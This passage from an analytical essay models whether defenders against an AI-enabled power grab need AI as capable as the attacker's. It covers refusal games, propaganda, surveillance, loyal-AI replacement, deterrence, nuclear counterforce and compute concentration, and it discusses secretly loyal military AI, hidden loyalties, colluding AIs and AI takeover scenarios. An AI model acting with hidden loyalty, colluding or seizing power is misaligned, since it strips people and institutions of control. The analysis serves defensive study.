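With c at 0.6 and nobody committed, the tipping point is 0.4. If a fifth of the people are committed, the tipping point rises to 0.52, which is enough to defeat an attempt with a strength of 0.5. This works only if the others know how many people are committed, so judges and officers have a reason to state publicly, in advance, which orders they would refuse.

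### More sources and more accurate sources

The discussion so far has assumed that the plotters don't manipulate people's information. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond 2013) models a regime that can use propaganda to look stronger than it is. Citizens in the model know that the regime has a reason to lie, but they can't fully correct for the propaganda.

His result is that a regime becomes harder to overthrow if the number of information sources stays the same and each source is accurate enough. More sources make it easier to overthrow if the cost of manipulating them also grows, unless the regime has strong economies of scale in controlling information. People often summarize this as more information helping an uprising and more reliable information hurting it, which is roughly right but omits these conditions.

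Propaganda can work better when people's estimates of an attempt's strength are otherwise accurate. A simplified example shows why, using the assumption in Lukyanov and Makhmudova that people take what they hear at face value. Let c be 0.3 and the attempt's true strength be 0.6, so that it should fail, and suppose propaganda makes it look like 0.8. If people's estimates are typically off by 0.1, the propaganda cuts the share who refuse from 94% to 32%, and the attempt succeeds. If estimates are typically off by 0.5, the same propaganda cuts the share only from 77% to 63%, and the attempt still fails. Accurate estimates lie close together, so the propaganda pushes most of them past the cut-off. When estimates are scattered, many people still believe the attempt is weak.

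Adding sources works differently, because the regime has to spend resources corrupting each one. A government that can lean on a single broadcaster may not be able to lean on 50 newspapers. Edmond makes an exception for economies of scale, and AI could weaken this protection by creating them. One model can write for 10,000 fake accounts almost as easily as for ten. If most of a country gets its news through one company's chatbot, a single change to the chatbot's instructions can slant the news for most of the country.

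Several mediocre sources under separate control may be more useful to defenders than one excellent source that the dominant actor can reach. Connecting everyone to everyone else does not clearly protect them. In the model in *Authoritarian Propaganda and Social Networks*, propaganda is most effective when information spreads between citizens either hardly at all or almost completely.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova also include an opposition leader who can lower people's estimates of the regime's strength. The leader does more of this when success is worth more relative to the cost of doing it, and less when acting is more dangerous for citizens. A cheap, open AI model would help mainly by reducing that cost. Their regime stops using propaganda when it is on the brink of collapse, because they assume that a regime that barely survives gains almost nothing by surviving. This probably doesn't carry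 over to a power grab, since plotters who expect prison if they fail would gain a great deal even by barely succeeding.

### What AI has done to help people agree

People have to agree on what they would refuse before they can refuse it together. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI system called the Habermas Machine could help people agree, in a series of experiments with 5,734 people in Britain.

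The participants worked in small groups, usually of five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group. Members ranked the statements and criticised the winner, and the system produced revised versions.

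To compare the system with people, the researchers appointed one member of each of 75 groups as a mediator, trained them and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. This is a modest margin, and the mediators were not professionals.

The discussions also increased agreement within groups. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentage of a group on one side of a question and the percentage on the other, grew by about eight points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't grow when people only read and rated each other's opinions. It did seem to grow when a human mediator's statement had beaten the machine's, which suggests that the procedure matters more than who or what runs it.

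An assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, used the system for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023, with similar results. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but views on Brexit did not change.

The Habermas Machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 Google DeepMind model that a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation*, calls "relatively small and dated". The Habermas Machine still outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger and newer model that was given instructions but no special training for the task. The essay attributes this to the training data, which recorded what real participants preferred and which the researchers have published. It also reports that the simulated election contributed most to the quality of the statements. For this kind of mediation, a defender with an old model and the right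 data could do better than one with a frontier model and no data.

The setting was much easier than a coup, however, because nobody was trying to sabotage the discussion and nobody risked anything by agreeing. The system doesn't check facts, so a group that believes a forged recording would get a well-written statement based on the forgery. Participants also never met or spoke to each other. This encourages frankness but builds little trust, which officers about to risk their careers together may need more than good wording.

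The method also still needs testing on groups as large as 1,000 people. The essay suggests splitting them into 100 tables of ten. The system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could check the statement at every level, which they couldn't do if one model summarised 1,000 opinions at once.

### Surveillance and impersonation

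AI can also help the plotters stop people from coordinating. Forethought expects loyal AI systems in government to make it much easier to watch citizens, censor them and identify political opponents. Talgatova argues in *Information Control in Autocracies* (2026) that researchers should study surveillance, censorship, propaganda and repression as parts of one system, and adds that how such systems affect regimes' survival in the long term is still unsettled.

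In the game, surveillance increases what a person can expect to lose by refusing. Suppose everyone who refuses loses 0.1, and those whom the plotters identify lose another 0.8 as punishment. The result depends heavily on whether the plotters can still punish people after the attempt has failed.

| Chance that the plotters identify a refuser | Tipping point if they punish in any case | Tipping point if they can punish only after succeeding |
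|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 62.5% | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Surveillance can't do better than identify everyone, but a dominant actor might reach that limit with ordinary face recognition and message scanning, long before it has a superhuman strategist. The defenders would then face the bottom row, however small the gap between the two sides' AI. They could still move from the middle column to the right-hand one without relying on AI, for example if courts and foreign governments credibly promised to protect and compensate people who refused.

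The plotters also don't need to watch everybody. If c is 0.6 and arrests reduce the committed share from 20% to 5%, the tipping point falls from 0.52 to 0.43, and an attempt of strength 0.5 succeeds again. Better AI probably does help plotters find a few hundred organisers in a mass of messages.

Impersonation works by changing what people believe. The Cairo Review's *The War over Wartime Narratives* warns that AI agents can produce persuasive messages on a huge scale while hiding who is behind them, creating a "synthetic consensus". A plotter could use this to make a coup appear to have already succeeded, without seizing a television station. On the night of the coup, every battalion commander might get a call in a friend's voice saying that the friend's unit has already joined.

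As with forged documents, the best defence is to check where the message came from. A commander who gets a message that seems to be from a friend can call the friend back on a known number or ask for a code word the two agreed on in person. Both checks take time and need working phone lines, and the two must have arranged the code word beforehand.

Fake participants could do just as much damage inside the defenders' networks. If 200 of the 1,000 members of a resistance group are AI agents who promise to refuse, the real members will overestimate their strength and may act too early. The agents could instead spread doubt within the group. A tool like the Habermas Machine, which gives every participant an equal vote, would present the agents' views as the group's. Admitting only people whom an existing member has met in person would keep most of the agents out, but the group would grow slowly.

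### When the plotters no longer need people

All of this assumes that the plotters need people to cooperate. A military government in Ghana once faced such widespread discontent that it handed power back to a more democratic government. Davidson, who tells this story in AXRP, thinks powerful AI could change the outcome in such a case, because a future junta could replace the people who stopped cooperating. Forethought likewise warns that strikes and civil disobedience might stop working after a coup, and that the new ruler could even replace the supporters who carried it out.

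The game can show how much replacement it takes. Suppose AI systems loyal to the plotters fill a share r of the posts that matter, and refusing still costs people c. Only the remaining 1 − r can refuse, and at the tipping point a share 1 − c of them do. The tipping point falls to

(1 − r)(1 − c)

Coordination therefore fails once r is greater than 1 − θ/(1 − c). If r is greater than 1 − θ, the attempt succeeds even if every remaining person refuses.

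| Share of posts that must refuse to stop the attempt (θ) | Refusal fails above this r if c is 0.6 | Refusal fails above this r if c is 0.3 | Even unanimous refusal fails above this r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 30% | 25% | 57% | 70% |
| 50% | Fails already | 29% | 50% |

In the middle row, where refusing is dangerous, the defenders lose if AI loyal to the dominant actor fills just over a quarter of the posts. Better tools for coordination could raise that limit to 57%, or almost 70% in the ideal case. Above 70%, the defenders lose however good those tools are. At that point, AI as strong as the dominant actor's would help them no more than weaker AI that is good enough to coordinate people, if they used it only to organise refusal.

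These percentages don't account for some posts being more important than others. Automating half of a tax office's work would give a president much less power than automating a tenth of an army's combat units. Davidson argues that 10% of military AI systems could be enough for a coup if they were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. Refusing to take part would not stop such a coup, because the plotters would not need the other 90%. Somebody would have to block the plotters' units by force, which is far more dangerous than staying in barracks.

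In the armed forces, the argument for mass refusal could therefore fail once around 10% of personnel had been replaced. In the civil service and the economy, it would probably hold for much longer, since a country needs most of its power stations, hospitals and ports to keep running. People could still make the country ungovernable after the plotters had initially succeeded, as they did in Ghana. How long they would keep that power depends partly on how much it costs to replace them. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and could cost less than $1 an hour once factories build them in large numbers, although robots would have to become much more capable before they could do every job.

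The share r counts only machines that obey the plotters. A robot that refuses illegal orders counts toward the defenders' side, so Forethought wants rules that make government AI follow the law and that prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. A fully automated army would have an r of 0 if it reliably obeyed the courts, but a mostly human army might already be past the limit if it had a few robot battalions loyal only to the president.

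## Stopping an attempt: force, computing capacity and deterrence

If a few robot battalions will arrest the legislature on the president's orders, it hardly matters how many people refuse to help. Defenders have to stop the robots by force or give the president a reason not to send them. How capable the defenders' AI must be depends on what they are trying to achieve.

Defeating the attacker means winning the fight, for example by retaking the capital and restoring the government. Denying the attacker a clean victory is easier. It may hold the capital, but the provinces, the ports and part of the army stay outside its control, and it faces a long struggle instead of a quick success. Deterrence means the attacker considers the likely result and decides not to try.

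### What it takes to deter

Suppose full control is worth 1 to the dominant actor, a failed attempt is worth 0, and its present position is worth v. If an attempt would succeed with probability p, the actor gains on average by trying only if p is greater than v.

A company head with billions of dollars and easy access to ministers might put v at 0.8, so any chance of failure above 20% would deter them. A president who expects to lose the next election and then go to prison might put v at 0.1, and would attempt a power grab unless the chance of failure were above 90%.

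In the ratio form of the contest function, m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. If m is 1, an attacker twice as strong as the defenders wins 67% of the time, and the remaining 33% chance of losing is enough to deter the company head. If m is 3, the same attacker wins 89% of the time, and the company head goes ahead. Defenders can therefore deter an attacker who is stronger than they are, but how much stronger depends on m and on how much the attacker already has.

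Threats can backfire by lowering v. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a chief executive orders the company's huge robot workforce to build an army of tiny drones after the government tries to break up the company. Promising safe retirement to leaders who step down peacefully would raise v.

Deterrence also depends on what the attacker knows. A secret defence deters nobody, but an attacker that can examine a defence can also practise against it, as it could with a downloaded warden. Some defences lose little by being public. For example, an attacker that knows loyal troops are spread across ten cities still has to deal with the troops in each one.

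### Denying a knockout and winning a war

Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* relies on this difference between winning and denying a clean victory. In the scenario, the AI kills almost everyone with engineered diseases. Buterin argued that better ventilation could cut transmission by a factor of 4, rapid testing by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. A patient who would normally infect 15 other people would then infect only 0.83 on average, and an outbreak shrinks when that number is below one. Defenders therefore need only a fixed level of protection, as long as the attacker can't respond. One commenter objected that a superintelligence would respond, by discouraging people from preparing and by attacking in several ways at once.

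Buterin's conclusion matters more here than the example, because a human plotter wants a living country to rule. He accepted that a biological war against AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thought a high probability of even partial failure would discourage an attack by an AI that already held a powerful position in the world. Such an AI has a high v, in the terms above.

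He set three conditions for this. Local authorities must run their own physical security, so that no single AI controls all of it. The attacker must not be able to disable everyone's defences at once by hacking, and it must not have persuaded people that defences are unnecessary.

Kokotajlo expected reality to be messier than his scenario and agreed that such measures could prevent a sudden defeat, but he did not think they could stop the AI from winning the war that followed. He argued that even if no superintelligence could hack France's power grid and networks, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. He added that the AI would have both greater skill and a stronger position.

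Kokotajlo also doubted that defence alone would be enough. Buterin wanted technology that "armors the sheep" and does not rely on hunting the wolves, but Kokotajlo pointed out that societies prevent murder mainly by catching murderers, because body armour for everyone isn't feasible. On that view, somebody must be able to overpower the attacker, which requires strength close to the attacker's or greater.

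Buterin asks whether the attacker would risk an attempt, while Kokotajlo asks who would win. Even an attacker who could defeat France would have reason to leave it alone if the losses from conquering it outweighed the gains. But this protects France only if the attacker cares about those losses. Robot soldiers have no families at home to grieve for them, and a ruler whose factories make drones very cheaply might regard the loss of 100,000 as a small expense.

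Lukas Finnveden raised a more specific doubt about Buterin's hope for local security. He thought it unlikely that the AI systems of all American police forces combined could compete with the national military's. He suggested dividing control within the military instead, with different units using different companies' AI, and thought the government might want several suppliers anyway. He worried that if all the systems were secretly hostile, they might collude and share the gains.

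Davidson asked why the AIs would collude when any one could strike a deal with humans and expose the rest. This objection is stronger against a human plotter, who would have to subvert several rival companies. If each of three executives independently has a 30% chance of reporting the approach, there is only a 34% chance that none of them does. Kokotajlo replied to Finnveden that the United States could arrange its forces to survive betrayal by one company's AI, but wouldn't. He argued that doing so would slow the country down against China, and that its leaders would already have decided the AI was trustworthy.

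### How fast a lead in thinking becomes a lead in force

Davidson's view that a six-month lag is tolerable depends on construction being slow. If an attacker needs three years to build a robot army, defenders who reach the same designs six months later still have two and a half years before the army is finished.

The attacker's slow construction helps defenders only if they can use the time. Their own factories also take years to build, so they would stay behind if they tried to match the attacker drone for drone. They gain more from the delay if they already have something that works, such as the existing army, or if their response is quicker than the attack, as withholding a building permit is quicker than building a factory.

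Slow rollout also protects against only some ways of seizing power by force. Forethought describes four that use military AI:

| How the attacker gets armed force | Does it have to build an army first? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Military robots obey one leader even when the order is illegal | No | Command rules that several people must apply |
| Military robots are secretly loyal to an outsider | No | Independent suppliers and audits |
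| The attacker hacks robots that the army already has | No | Repaired software and varied designs |
| The attacker secretly builds its own weapons | Yes | Inspection of factories and supplies |

Davidson's argument applies to the last row. In the other three rows, the state has already done the slow work, so the attacker could take over in days.

Even the last row may change faster than it seems. Forethought estimates that AI from a single project could do more thinking about weapons in a few months than the rest of the world does in ten years. The company in its drone scenario openly built factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business, then used them to make weapons. Before that switch, an inspector looking only for arms factories would have found none. Forethought therefore wants oversight to depend on what machinery could make, regardless of its stated purpose.

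The size of the attacker's lead matters a great deal for hacking, because an attacker far ahead might find many unknown flaws in many kinds of robot at once. The danger is greater if one company's AI has designed most of the military's systems and reused the same software in them. A few flaws could then be enough to disable or capture most of those systems. Varied designs make the defenders safer even if their AI is no more capable.

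Forethought also suggests a human-controlled off-switch for autonomous weapons, one that doesn't depend on a neural network behaving well. A simple circuit that cuts the power works as well against a highly capable AI as against a weaker one, if the attacker can't reach the switch or the people who hold it. Forethought's other suggestions include a rule that autonomous weapons never fire on citizens inside their own country, which would leave any response to an uprising to human soldiers.

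### Nuclear weapons and the idea of having enough

The oldest version of the claim that a weaker side needs only a fixed amount of strength comes from nuclear strategy. In *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), which he edited, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the main purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but from now on must be to avert them. He reasoned that if 2,000 bombs are enough to destroy the other side's economy, it matters little whether that side has 2,000 bombs or 6,000.

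Supporters of minimum deterrence turned this into a policy. They wanted a small force that was certain to survive an attack and able to do unacceptable damage afterwards. French strategists called it deterrence of the strong by the weak. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, describe the same logic in relations between the United States and China. The United States might win an all-out war but would not risk losing even one major city to win it. They report that Chinese strategists speak of "asymmetric strategic stability", which requires both sides to remain vulnerable but not to have equal arsenals.

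The weak point of deterrence is the assumption that the defender's weapons would survive a first strike. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that their survival depends on the attacker's technology. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled a surprise American nuclear attack and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying Russia's entire long-range arsenal. *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) argues that accurate missiles have made hardened silos much less safe and that better sensors are making mobile weapons easier to find.

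A standard formula gives the chance that one warhead destroys a missile silo:

1 − 0.5^((R/E)²)

R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the silo. E is the distance from the silo within which half of all warheads land. If E equals R, one warhead has a 50% chance of destroying it.

Suppose the defender has 100 silos and needs 25 missiles left after an attack. If an attacker with 200 such warheads aims two at each silo, a quarter of the silos survive, which leaves the defender with exactly the 25 missiles it needs.

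Now the attacker halves its typical miss distance. Each warhead has a 94% chance of destroying its target, and on average fewer than one of the 100 silos survives two warheads. The defender's arsenal hasn't changed, but it is no longer a deterrent. To be left with 25 missiles against the same 200 warheads, the defender would need about 213 silos. The requirement is now about 25 + 0.94W, where W is the number of warheads, so the defender would need almost one new silo for every warhead the attacker added. In the moving-threshold formula, c is now 0.94, and a contest that suited Brodie's view has become close to an arms race.

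Accuracy is useless against a submarine that nobody can find, so a defender needs little to deter an attack as long as the ocean hides its submarines. Critics of the 2006 calculation also pointed out that it assumed Russia would have no warning, which a president planning such an attack could not count on. A 5% chance that a few missiles survive may be enough to deter a country that values its cities.

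AI could affect both hiding and warning. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence would give a state a decisive military advantage only if it suddenly undermined nuclear deterrence. If it improved weapons gradually, other states could develop their own AI and keep up. They note that in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to favour "highly survivable systems", weapons that a first strike could not reliably destroy. AI that located every submarine would defeat the purpose of that agreement, even if no state built new warheads.

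This protection does not extend to a country's own institutions. A supreme court can't threaten the president with a nuclear strike, and the president would normally control the weapons. Foreign governments are unlikely to risk a nuclear war over a coup abroad. Their arsenals matter more afterwards, since Forethought warns that coup leaders in the country with the most advanced AI might go on to dominate the rest of the world. Domestic institutions can still copy the way the silos are dispersed. A legislature that can meet in any of 20 towns is harder to capture than one with better guards at a single building.

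### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) applies deterrence to AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They describe a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligent AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first covertly, then with open cyberattacks, and perhaps eventually with missile strikes on its data centres.

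If disabling the attacker's data centres can stop an attempt, that supports the view that defenders only need AI that is strong enough. A frontier data centre is large, stationary and needs a great deal of electricity. A country whose AI is two years out of date could still cut the power lines. The attacker's more capable models don't make the building harder to hit unless they also improve its defences.

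Katzke and Futerman had described similar attacks a few months earlier, but as a danger rather than a source of stability. A nuclear power that expected a rival's AI to make its own deterrent useless would see the project as a threat to its survival. It might choose a limited attack, using hacking, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. The attack would have to come before the AI was finished, because rivals could no longer deter the owner of an AI that gave a decisive advantage.

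In their view, a state can race without this risk only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do, it keeps the project secret, or its rivals believe they could win the race themselves. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. They propose an agreement not to build superintelligence, with inspections so that each side can check the other. They model the situation as one in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to.

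Other critics doubt that the threat would deter at all. In his 2025 essay *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because rivals can't easily see how close an AI project is to success or be confident that an attack would stop it. Rivals would recognize a missile launch, but they could miss a model passing some dangerous level of ability during an ordinary week of training.

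A power grab adds further difficulties. An executive can plant a hidden loyalty in an AI within a project that looks normal from abroad, so foreign intelligence services may have nothing to react to. Once training is over, destroying one data centre may achieve little if copies of the weights exist elsewhere. A foreign attack could also help the plotters by giving them a pretext for seizing power. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a president uses AI to stage a cyberattack, blames it on a foreign power and invokes emergency powers.

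Defenders inside the country can make a less violent version of the same threat. A court could order a utility to disconnect a data centre, or a cloud company to stop serving a customer. The court would not need to understand the customer's AI, but it would need people at the utility or the cloud company to carry out the order.

### Equal models, unequal numbers

Even if the gap in quality disappeared, because someone published the dominant actor's model or open models caught up, the two sides would still have very different amounts of AI.

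The leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, so the two should need about the same hardware. The cloud company Hyperstack found that K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes. vLLM's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, sets a minimum of eight GB300s, among Nvidia's newest AI chips, and recommends several machines for real traffic. The model needs 32 of the older H100 chips, according to SGLang's *Kimi K3*. Hyperstack rents out 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year.

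A large newspaper or a supreme court could afford that and could still get answers quickly. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that 16 GB300 chips can produce 370 tokens a second for one user, up from 118 before the developers added a technique that guesses several tokens ahead and then checks them. At that speed, a judge with a single question would wait little longer for an answer than someone with far more computing capacity.

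The two sides differ in how many questions each can ask at once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity, measured in H100s, the five largest AI developers were using in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Roughly how many 32-chip installations that makes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 54,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 49,000 |
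| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 37,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 31,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 19,000 |

The estimates are uncertain, and OpenAI's true figure could be anywhere from 1.25 to 2.19 million. The last column is a rough guide because an H100-equivalent measures how much arithmetic a chip can do, and large models also need a lot of memory. About half of OpenAI's capacity in 2025 went to research and training. Most of the rest served customers, but a company that wanted to seize power could stop serving them to free up that capacity.

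The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The world had more than 15 million in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. So most AI computing capacity was probably outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI also concludes this, though it expects the laboratories' share to grow.

Ownership of AI computing capacity is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone holds around a quarter of the capacity sold since 2022 (Epoch AI, *Who owns the world's compute?*), about three-quarters of it in chips Google designed itself.

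OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. This gives defenders a possible check that needs no AI. If executives at a company that rents its chips attempted a power grab, its providers could switch the chips off if they noticed in time. No outside provider could do this to Google, because it owns its chips. If the government were the dominant actor, it could order all of these companies to keep its systems running and to disconnect the defenders, many of whom rent from the same providers.

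Defenders also can't buy hardware once and stop. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than the 2.6-fold growth in raw computing capacity. A defender that kept the same machines for that year would have seen its share of the total fall by almost four-fifths. (A dominant actor that reinvests its profits in hardware could move ahead faster still.)

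### What a hundred times as many copies can do

Suppose both sides run the same model, the defenders with 10 copies and the attacker with 1,000. This hundredfold difference is modest by the standard of the table above. One per cent of OpenAI's capacity would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents. At Hyperstack's price, they would cost about $305 million a year, which a medium-sized country could afford but a court could not.

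Both sides want to search 100,000 pieces of software for a flaw that would let someone take control of the army's drones. One AI copy takes ten minutes to search each piece. The attacker's copies finish in about 17 hours and the defenders' in about 69 days. If there is one flaw, and both sides start at the same time and search in random order, the defenders have a 1 in 200 chance of finding it first.

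But the defenders can start earlier. If they begin three months before the attacker has a reason to look, 10 copies are enough. Once they have checked everything, another 990 copies would add nothing, so this task has a saturation point in the number of copies as well as in their quality. The attacker can raise that point only by making the software larger or adding flaws to it.

Many jobs don't divide so neatly, because some steps have to wait for others. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 how severely this limits the gain from working in parallel. If a share s of a job can't be divided, n copies finish it faster than one copy by a factor of

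1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

| Share that can't be divided | Speed-up with 10 copies | Speed-up with 1,000 copies | Attacker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000 | 100 times |
| 1% | 9.2 | 91 | 9.9 times |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 1.9 times |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.1 times |

If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a thousand AI copies finish it less than twice as fast as ten copies. Drafting an emergency court application is probably this kind of job. Ten copies can look up precedents at once, but somebody has to settle the argument before anyone can write it, and the judge then reads at human speed. Extra copies don't help persuade a general faster either, because that takes a single conversation.

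Extra copies can also make separate attempts at the same problem. If each copy has a 1% chance of thinking of a workable plan, 10 copies have about a 10% chance that at least one of them finds one, and 1,000 are almost certain to. If each has a 30% chance, 10 copies have a 97% chance. Having many copies therefore matters most for rare ideas, such as a way around a defence that everyone thought was complete. The attacker also has to recognise the good plan among 1,000 candidates.

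Only some defensive work is easy to split among many copies of an AI. Reading government orders, comparing logs, repairing software and briefing thousands of local officials can all be split this way. The amount of this work is often fixed, so a small number of copies can finish it if they start early. Deciding what to do about the results is harder to split, so having more copies gives the attacker less of an advantage there, and defenders need fewer of them.

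The dangerous tasks are those that can easily be split among many copies of an AI and whose size the attacker chooses. If 1,000 copies each phone a different officer on the same night, 10 defending copies can protect only 10 of the officers at a time. The defenders then need as many copies as the attacker, unless protecting someone takes less computing capacity than deceiving them. It may well take less, because a weak warden provided most of the benefit of a strong one in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, and a model small enough to run on a phone would use the officer's own hardware.

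The same is true of hacking. Mantell and Stewart report an Epoch AI test in which the open model GLM-5.3 studied published security fixes for the Firefox browser and worked out how to attack versions that didn't have them yet. It broke into six recent versions without human help, at about $1,000 each, but failed with Chrome. If the price per target stays fixed, an attacker with a hundred times the budget can attack about a hundred times as many targets. The cost of defence doesn't rise in the same way, because one update protects every machine that installs it. In this case, defenders most need to distribute fixes quickly.

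It is harder to manage with fewer drones and soldiers. A drone can be in only one place at a time, and a defender who is outnumbered a hundred to one can't compensate by starting the battle three months early. If the fight resembles the battles Hwang studied, where relative numbers largely decided the result, a better plan would not make up for that difference.

### Sharing access to frontier systems

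Most of the defences so far are meant to make a gap between the attacker's AI and the defenders' AI harmless. Forethought also proposes narrowing the gap by making sure that no single person or group has sole use of the most capable AI. How widely that AI should be shared depends on what it can do.

| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Political and strategic advice | The public where possible; otherwise employees, board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |
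| AI research | The developer's employees and outside auditors |
| Hacking | At first, only the people who secure critical systems |
| Weapons design | Few users, with several government bodies overseeing them |

The categories reflect two opposite dangers. Terrorists could design weapons with superhuman AI if everyone were able to, while a person who alone had that ability might seize power. Forethought argues that limiting access to a small number of independent users reduces both risks, as long as several parties monitor each user. It considers access for a single actor the worst arrangement for coup risk, and warns that even a system nobody is allowed to use is dangerous if one insider can bypass the restrictions.

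Its list of proposed users includes legislators, with representatives of every major party, so that a president whose party holds a majority can't keep the system from the opposition. Courts have mainly an oversight role, such as the power to veto unlawful orders to military AI. Giving judges a frontier model of their own would be a natural extension. A court that has to rule overnight on an emergency decree could use it to find weaknesses in the government's argument.

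Forethought recommends that the armed forces use several suppliers, which must not all depend on the same AI project. If three companies delivered three different drones, all designed with one laboratory's model, that laboratory might have subverted all three.

The number of suppliers also matters less than what their machines do in a crisis. Three equal suppliers would each control a third of the force, and Davidson has suggested that a tenth could be enough for a coup if the rest did not intervene. Dividing the contracts therefore protects a country only if the other two-thirds would act against the disloyal third. Those machines would need rules about when they may act and whose orders count, and they would need to be capable enough to win.

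This remedy is close to the parity view. Forethought expects projects of similar capability to be able to monitor each other's systems, and says this would be impossible if one project had a large lead. For the same reason, it opposes merging the leading projects unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If they do merge, Forethought wants legislative committees and courts to oversee the combined project, ideally along with allied governments, and several organisations to be able to sell access to its models.

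A dominant actor could interfere with access to any AI hosted on its own servers. Contracts and laws make that harder, and Forethought notes that a government can't change a supplier's terms of service on its own. Neither would stop someone who has already decided to break the law. A copy of the weights in a legislature's own data centre would still work during a coup, but it would also give thieves and foreign spies another place to steal them from.

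The legislature would need chips as well as model weights. A law could require the largest developers to set aside a small share of their computing capacity for independent institutions. With one per cent, those institutions would still be outnumbered by about a hundred to one, but they would have enough to check software or read every government order if they started early. The chips would have to be in buildings whose electricity the dominant actor doesn't control.

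## Whether a lead fades, holds or compounds

A hundred-to-one disadvantage this year could shrink to ten to one or grow to ten thousand to one in five years. A lead fades if followers copy the leader's methods faster than the leader finds new ones. It compounds if being ahead helps the leader pull further ahead, for example because better AI does better AI research.

### Two kinds of growth

In an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Vitalik Buterin said that if every AI improves exponentially, the ratios between rivals' power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the ratio between the leader's power and its rivals' increases, even if the leader starts only slightly ahead.

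The table below follows a leader that starts 20% ahead. In the exponential case, both sides grow at a steady 10% a month. In the faster case, a side's growth rate rises with its capability, from 10% a month at a capability of 1 to 20% at a capability of 2.

| Month | Follower, exponential | Leader, exponential | Ratio | Follower, faster | Leader, faster | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
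| 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 4.3 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 6.0 |

The leader's capability in the faster case would become infinite soon after month 8, so real growth would have to slow down before then.

The follower stays 1.8 months behind under exponential growth and 1.7 months behind under faster growth, because it takes the same path as the leader from a lower starting point. The gap in ability can therefore grow rapidly while the lag in months stays constant. The lag itself grows only if the leader gains something from being first that the follower won't have when it reaches the same level, such as control of most of the available chips.

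Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithm or a technology that multiplies computing power by a hundred. Whoever found it first could use it to find all the other improvements before anyone else. He doubts that rivals would stay close to each other in such an unpredictable race.

### How gradual progress could produce a decisive lead

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a lead can become dangerous without any sudden leap. "Decisive strategic advantage" is Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Kokotajlo accepted the premise that AI progress would resemble the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed, with many projects improving continuously, and still saw at least a 30% chance that one project would be able to take over the world if it chose to. Some people had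 concluded from the same premise that no single project could get that far ahead.

His argument began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 Elo points stronger than the entire world of 1910, which means ten-to-one odds of winning. If a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world then, a three-year lead would be enough with technology advancing ten times as fast, and about four months would be enough at a hundred times the speed.

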